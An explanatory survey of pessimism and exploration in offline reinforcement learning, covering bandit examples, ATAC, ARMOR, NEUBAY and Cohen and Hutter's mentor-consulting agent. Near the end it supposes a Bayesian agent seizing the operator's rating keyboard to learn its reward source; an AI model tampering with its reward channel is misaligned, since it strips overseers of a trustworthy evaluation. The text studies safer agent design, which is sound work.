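Ni and colleagues built a small test that shows how much reward a pessimistic agent can miss. The agent has 100 pulls on a two-armed bandit, where each pull gives a reward of 1 or 0. The logs contain only pulls of one arm, which gives a reward of 1 half the time. The researchers trained an ensemble of reward models on these logs, whose predictions differed about ten times as much for the unseen arm as for the logged one.

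An agent that subtracts a large enough multiple of this disagreement always pulls the familiar arm, even if the other arm would give a reward every time. Taking the minimum over the models has the same effect if any of them predicts a value clearly below 0.5 for the other arm. The agent can't correct the mistake from its own pulls, because pulling the familiar arm gives no information about the other one.

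A simple alternative is to pull the unseen arm ten times and keep pulling it only if more than five of those pulls give a reward. The table shows the average total reward.

| How often the unseen arm pays | Always pull the familiar arm | Test the unseen arm first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of pulls | 50 | 46 |
| 90% of pulls | 50 | 90 |
| Unknown, with every rate equally likely | 50 | 60 |

Testing the unseen arm loses 4 if the arm is bad and gains 40 if it is good. Ni and colleagues trained an agent without a penalty, and it learned to test the arm similarly. This agent earned slightly less than the pessimistic agent when the unseen arm was worse and much more when it was better.

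Besides testing, a designer can keep the agent from getting stuck by judging it on its improvement over an existing policy or by letting it ask a mentor.

### Measuring improvement over a reference policy

Many organizations that might use offline learning already have a working policy, such as a hand-written driving rule. They mainly want to know that the new policy won't be worse. *Relative pessimism* therefore maximizes the worst-case improvement over a *reference policy*:

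max over policies π of min over models M of [J(π, M) − J(reference, M)]

J(π, M) is the return of π if model M is correct, and the minimum is over every model that fits the data. The reference policy's improvement over itself is zero in every model, so the policy with the highest worst-case improvement has a worst case of at least zero. If the true model is one of those that fit the data, that policy's true improvement is at least its worst case, so it is at least as good as the reference.

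Maximizing the worst-case return has no such guarantee. *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with five squares in a row. The agent starts in the middle and earns 0.1 at the left end or 1.0 at the right end. The logs contain only trips to the left, while the reference policy always goes right. In a simplified version, two models fit the logs, one in which the way to the right is open and one in which it is blocked.

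| Policy | Value if open | Value if blocked | Lowest value | Lowest improvement over the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| Go right (reference) | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximizes its lowest value goes left. If the path on the right is open, it earns a tenth of what the existing policy would have earned. An agent that maximizes its lowest improvement over the existing policy goes right. If that path is blocked, it earns nothing, but the existing policy would have earned nothing either.

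Relative pessimism can improve on a reference policy even when the data don't cover it, because uncertainty that affects both the reference and the new policy cancels out. Suppose a warehouse robot's reference route crosses a bridge that no logged trip used, and the route is worth 4 in one model and 12 in another. A shortcut after the bridge adds 1 in both models, and a well-logged route is worth 6 in both. Maximizing worst-case value selects the logged route, since the bridge with the shortcut could be worth only 5. Maximizing worst-case improvement over the reference selects the bridge with the shortcut, which gains 1 in either model, while the logged route could be 6 worse than the reference.

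### The critic as an adversary

ATAC, which kept simulated robots upright under wrong rewards, is a form of relative pessimism that needs no dynamics model. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the policy that collected the data as the reference. For a policy π and a critic f, they define

D(π, f) = average over the data of [f(s, π's action) − f(s, logged action)]

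The actor tries to raise D. The critic tries to lower

D(π, f) + β · (average squared Bellman error of f)

Training therefore pushes the critic towards values that rate the actor below the logged behaviour, and the second term keeps those values consistent with the logged rewards and transitions.

With unlimited data, this gives a lower bound on the improvement for any β ≥ 0. If f is the true Q-function of π, its Bellman error is zero, and D equals (1 − γ) times the true difference in return between π and the policy that collected the data. The critic can always choose this function, so the function it chooses can't give a higher D. If π is the policy that collected the data, D is zero for any f.

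At β = 0 the critic does not use the rewards, and the actor imitates the data. A developer who can run a few tests could start there and raise β gradually, with little risk of falling below the data-collecting policy. With limited data, the possible shortfall grows with β, so the guarantee no longer holds when β is very large. On one Hopper dataset, ATAC beat the data-collecting policy for β from 0.01 to 10.

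Cheng and colleagues also tested a version that lowers the value of the starting state instead of D. It is a neural-network implementation of Xie and colleagues' method, which applies pessimism only at the starting state. The table shows median final scores over ten runs, with β tuned separately for each version and dataset.

| Dataset | Policy that collected the data | Relative pessimism | Absolute pessimism |
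|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 64.3 | 94.8 | 39.7 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 64.7 | 111.9 | 46.5 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 82.6 | 114.2 | 104.9 |
| Hopper, medium | 44.2 | 85.6 | 94.8 |
| Pen, human | 207.8 | 53.1 | 61.7 |

On two of the medium-expert datasets, the absolute version did worse than the policy that had collected its data, a failure that relative pessimism should prevent. Relative pessimism wasn't always better, though, and on the human pen data both versions did much worse than the demonstrators. ATAC didn't improve on the data-collecting policy on any of the human or cloned datasets, however carefully the researchers tuned β. The guarantee assumes that the policy network can represent the demonstrators' behavior, and the researchers suspect that theirs couldn't.

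### A reference policy from outside the data

The data-collecting policy is a poor reference if the data come from a different task. *ARMOR* (2022) therefore extends ATAC with a dynamics model so that any policy can be the reference. In a later version by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the adversary is a single neural network that predicts transitions and rewards. It is trained to fit the data while making the current policy's predicted return as low as possible relative to the reference policy's. The algorithm generates rollouts with both policies, so it can compare them in states that the data don't cover.

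The experiments tested ARMOR's guarantee on 14 datasets of mediocre locomotion or robot-hand behavior. The reference policy was cloned from expert data, so it often chose actions that these datasets didn't contain. ARMOR was no worse than the reference on all 14 datasets and clearly better on five. Without the expert reference, ARMOR had learned almost nothing from the same data on most of the hand tasks.

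The test was fairly lenient. "No worse" meant that the confidence intervals overlapped, and the learned policy was a correction added to the reference's action, so it started close to a good policy. The guarantee also depends on the adversary finding a model close to the worst one, and Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that it can fail if the adversary is too weak.

ARMOR can't improve a reference policy that is already the best policy in some model that fits the data. No policy improves on the reference in that model, so the worst-case improvement can't exceed zero. This holds even for a reckless reference. If the warehouse ramp leads to the dock in one plausible model, and the reference is the best policy in that model, ARMOR returns it unchanged. Running ARMOR again with its own output as the reference also gives no further improvement.

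The choice of reference therefore partly determines what the agent is trying to achieve. Bhardwaj and colleagues draw the same conclusion about worst-case return and worst-case *regret*, the loss compared with the best policy for the true model. Suppose an agent in the two-armed problem has to fix its policy in advance, and the unseen arm's average reward could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Always pulling the familiar arm gives the highest worst-case return, 0.5 per pull, but its worst-case regret is also 0.5. Choosing an arm by coin flip halves both to 0.25. The two goals lead an online learner to the same policy because it can eventually resolve the uncertainty, but an offline learner can't, so its designer has to choose between them.

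### Averaging over models and adapting

A Bayesian agent maximizes its average return over the plausible models, weighted by how probable each one is:

max over policies π of the average of J(π, M) over models M

In the two-armed problem, averaging over the possible payment rates does not by itself improve the result. If every rate is equally likely, the unseen arm pays 0.5 on average, the same as the familiar one. The gain from 50 to 60 comes from reacting to the first ten pulls, so the policy has to depend on past results.

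Ni and colleagues credit Ghosh and others with bringing this idea to offline learning in 2022. The true environment doesn't change, but the agent doesn't know which model describes it, so the correct model is effectively a hidden part of the state. The history of actions and outcomes contains clues about which model is correct, and a policy trained across many models can learn to collect and use them. Unlike exploration during online training, this adaptation happens within an episode through the policy's memory, without further training of its weights.

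The algorithm that Ghosh and others tested still used some pessimism. According to Ni and colleagues, it adapted by means of an ensemble of critics, and it trained each of them on SAC-N's minimum target. Ni and colleagues' own algorithm, NEUBAY, has no uncertainty penalty:

1. It trains 100 dynamics models on the logs.
2. It starts a rollout from a logged state, together with the history that led to it, and picks one model at random for the whole rollout.
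3. It continues until the episode ends or the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the logs.
4. It trains an actor and a critic, both with memory, on a mixture of logged and imagined histories.

Keeping the same model throughout a rollout is essential. Suppose half the models predict that the ramp leads to the dock and half that it ends at a gate. If the algorithm picked a new model at every step, as MOPO does, the outcome of one imagined trip up the ramp could not be used to predict the outcome of the next. With a fixed model, a robot that reaches the gate once will find it there again, so the policy can learn to turn back and avoid the ramp for the rest of the rollout.

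Adding models to NEUBAY's ensemble gives the policy more possible environments to train in, whereas taking the minimum over a larger ensemble makes an agent more pessimistic. With 100 models, NEUBAY's average score on 12 D4RL locomotion datasets was 80.1. The average fell to 71.6 with 20 models and to 65.9 with five.

NEUBAY needs long rollouts because it has no penalty to limit the critic's errors at the states where rollouts end. In most tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the longest quarter of its rollouts lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. Ni and colleagues used layer normalization in the dynamics models to keep predictions stable over such long rollouts. The normalization limits the size of each predicted change in the state, just as it limits the size of a critic's output. If each step can change the state by at most c, H steps can change it by at most Hc. In one test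 without normalization, the predicted states began to grow out of control after about ten steps.

### Where the Bayesian agent did better

Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets. They used the NeoRL benchmark alongside D4RL. NeoRL's data comes from more predictable policies, so it covers fewer situations. For each group of tasks, the table compares NEUBAY's average score with that of the best conservative method. The comparison includes only model-based methods for the last two groups.

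| Tasks | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Robot hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY had the highest average score of any method on seven of the 33 datasets, and three of those gains were statistically significant. On the cloned pen data, for example, it raised the best score from 74.1 to 91.3.

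NEUBAY's success depended on the quality and coverage of the data. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 low-quality datasets, such as those from random policies. It did best on medium-quality data with moderate coverage, where it was among the best on 5 of 7 datasets. On medium-quality data with narrow coverage, it was among the best on only 3 of 15, so conservative methods were usually the better choice there. Narrow datasets contain little information about what happens outside them, and the ensemble may not represent the plausible outcomes well.

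Ni and colleagues tested which parts of the design mattered by removing the agent's memory or adding a penalty for model disagreement. The averages for the hand and AntMaze exclude tasks where NEUBAY scored zero.

| Tasks | NEUBAY | Without memory | Small penalty | Large penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 75.8 | 79.8 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 66.8 | 61.5 | 42.5 |
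| Robot hand | 42.2 | 36.4 | 33.7 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze | 43.2 | 1.3 | 5.0 | 12.0 |

Memory made little difference to NEUBAY on locomotion tasks, and on NeoRL the agent did slightly better without it. Adapting, which the two-armed example suggests is the source of the benefit, therefore can't explain most of NEUBAY's performance on those tasks. Its long rollouts probably do. In AntMaze, memory was essential, but NEUBAY still did far worse than the best conservative method.

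Penalties also had mixed effects. Large ones significantly lowered scores on six of eight low-quality datasets, as expected from the two-armed example. But the right penalty raised the score from 20.8 to 35.9 on the human pen data and from 24.5 to 48.2 on the random hopper data, one of the low-quality datasets. The two gains required different penalty weights. NEUBAY also has two settings that the researchers tuned for each dataset in the simulator.

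Ni and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why averaging can require less of the data. Uehara and Sun's worst-case guarantee divides each candidate model's error where the policy goes by its error on the logged data, then uses the highest ratio. A single model that fits the logs perfectly but is wrong where the policy goes makes this ratio infinite. The Bayesian version averages each error over the models before dividing. Suppose one model has 99% of the probability, with errors of 0.02 where the policy goes and 0.01 on the data, and another has 1%, with errors of 0.5 and 0. The Bayesian ratio is then only about 2.5. Ni and colleagues prove that it never exceeds the worst-case ratio, and they use it to construct a problem in which the Bayesian policy has an advantage, though this doesn't show that such problems are common.

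### The price of finding out

In the two-armed problem, a bad test wastes at most ten pulls, but other tests can't be undone. Suppose the robot has 100 trips left, each worth 5 on its usual route. The ramp would add 1 per trip, but there is a 10% chance that it will collapse and destroy the robot on the first attempt. Trying the ramp gains 100 with probability 0.9 and loses 500 with probability 0.1, for an average gain of 40, so a Bayesian agent would take the risk. If the chance of collapse were 20%, trying the ramp would lose 20 on average, and the agent would stay away.

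So the Bayesian agent weighs possible disasters against ordinary gains, and it relies on its models to estimate how likely those disasters are. An ensemble trained on logs without any accidents may contain no model in which the ramp collapses. Ni and colleagues recommend their method for settings where the agent can safely adapt after deployment, and suggest restoring uncertainty penalties where safety is critical.

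### Asking a mentor

An agent could instead get its information from someone who already knows what is safe. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent that plans for the worst plausible case but can hand any decision to a *mentor*, such as a human or a policy known to be safe. The agent learns online. It starts with a list of possible world-models and a list of models of how the mentor behaves. Each model has a *prior*, its probability before any data, which the agent updates by Bayes' rule after each observation.

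All values lie between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent decides as follows:

1. It adds world-models to a set, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds β.
2. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case value over this set, and calls that value Y.
3. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random according to their probabilities. X is the value of following that mentor-model in that world-model.
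4. It draws a positive random number Z, for example one between 0 and 2.
5. If X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its own policy.

Suppose the robot assigns 98% of the probability to three models of the ramp and spreads the other 2% over many others. Its usual route is worth 0.5 in all of them.

| World-model | Probability | Value of taking the ramp |
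|---|---|---|
| The ramp leads to the dock | 0.60 | 0.9 |
| The ramp ends at a gate | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| The ramp collapses | 0.08 | 0 |

With β = 0.5, the set contains only the first model, and the robot takes the ramp. With β = 0.8, the set also contains the second model, so the ramp's worst-case value is 0.3 and the robot keeps to its usual route. With β = 0.95, the set contains all three models. If the robot then draws a pair of models in which following the mentor is worth 0.8, there is a 15% chance that Z is below 0.3 and the robot asks the mentor.

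Here a model affects the result only if it is probable enough, whereas in a minimum over an ensemble every member counts equally and a single odd network can determine the result. As evidence accumulates, the agent can also drop models that predict badly, so its pessimism can fade even though β stays fixed.

### Matching the mentor

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's own policy eventually either exceeds the mentor's or is lower by at most an arbitrarily small amount. They also prove that the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero.

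As long as a plausible pair of models predicts that the mentor could do much better, the agent has some chance of asking. Each time it asks, it sees what the mentor does and what follows. Eventually, all the models in its set correctly predict the results of the mentor's behaviour. Copying the mentor then has a worst-case value close to its true value, and the agent's own policy has a worst-case value at least as high.

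The agent can also outperform its mentor. In one of their examples, the mentor flips a fair coin, earning 1 for heads and 0.5 for tails, for an average of 0.75. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β. But it can do better than the mentor only where it has learned enough. In the two-armed problem, a mentor who always pulls the familiar arm would never teach the agent anything about the other one.

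Both results assume that the true environment and the mentor's real policy are on the agent's lists, and that real rewards never fall below some small positive number. Neither result gives a time limit. Cohen and Hutter point out that general bounds on how much the agent loses along the way are impossible, because some environments contain traps from which no agent can recover. They showed in other work that a stronger guarantee, that the agent eventually becomes optimal in every environment, rules out safe behaviour.

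### Respecting precedent

Their main safety result covers any event that has never happened before, even if the designers didn't think of it. The probability that the agent ever causes such an event for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

(1 − β) / (c · w)

Here w is the prior probability of the true world-model, and c is the ratio of a second world-model's prior probability to w. The second world-model matches the true one until the event happens, then gives zero reward forever.

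The two models make the same predictions until the event happens, so observations before then leave the twin exactly c times as probable as the truth. If β is high enough, the twin is always in the agent's set, so any plan that would cause the event immediately has a worst-case value of zero. The agent either finds a plan with a positive worst-case value or, if Y = 0, asks the mentor. It doesn't need a description of the event, because the twin is already among its models. The theorem requires the list of models to contain such a twin, which it can for events that are computationally simple enough to detect.

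The guarantee can require extreme pessimism. If w is 0.001, c is 0.01 and β is 0.99, the formula gives 1,000, which is useless as a bound on a probability. A 1% bound requires a β of 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while, so that the true model becomes much more probable before the agent takes over. If that raised w to 0.9, a β of about 0.99991 would give the same 1% bound.

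The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones. An agent that is very unlikely to be the first to cause an accident is also very unlikely to be the first to use a harmless shortcut, if the shortcut's twin is as probable as the accident's. Every moment is also new in some way, so an agent with a very high β may at first assign all its plans a worst-case value of zero and keep asking for help. Cohen and Hutter prove that it asks only a finite number of times, but that number could be large.

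### How far to trust the mentor, the prior and the approximation

The safety theorem limits only what the agent does on its own. If the mentor causes an accident, the agent hasn't broken the rule, and the accident is no longer unprecedented. A supervisor who watches the agent and steps in would have to recognize every dangerous plan, but the mentor only has to avoid causing disasters itself. That is easier if disasters require complicated sequences of actions that a person would never take by accident.

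An agent that simply imitated the mentor would have many of the same advantages. Cohen and Hutter argue that their agent should do better than a human mentor, because people often miss patterns that the evidence makes 99% certain. They present this argument as informal and offer no proof or experiment to support it apart from the coin example.

They also compare their agent with a purely Bayesian one in an informal example. Suppose an operator rates an agent's work by typing a number. In one world-model, the reward is whatever number someone enters at the keyboard. In another, it is the operator's satisfaction. A Bayesian agent could benefit from seizing the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent with both models in its set would value that plan by the second model, in which it earns little. This holds only if the second model is probable enough to be in the set, which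 depends on the prior and on β.

The largest practical obstacle is computation. Updating the probabilities of every world-model in a rich enough list is intractable, and Cohen and Hutter say that their agent is feasible only with very simple lists. An ensemble of neural networks is an obvious substitute, but training the networks only to fit the data does nothing to ensure that one of them matches experience perfectly and then predicts disaster after the first unfamiliar action. MOReL comes closer, since its HALT state acts as a disaster wherever the models disagree too much. That rule still fails in the ramp example if all the models agree that the gate is open, whereas the pessimistic twin doesn't depend on disagreement.
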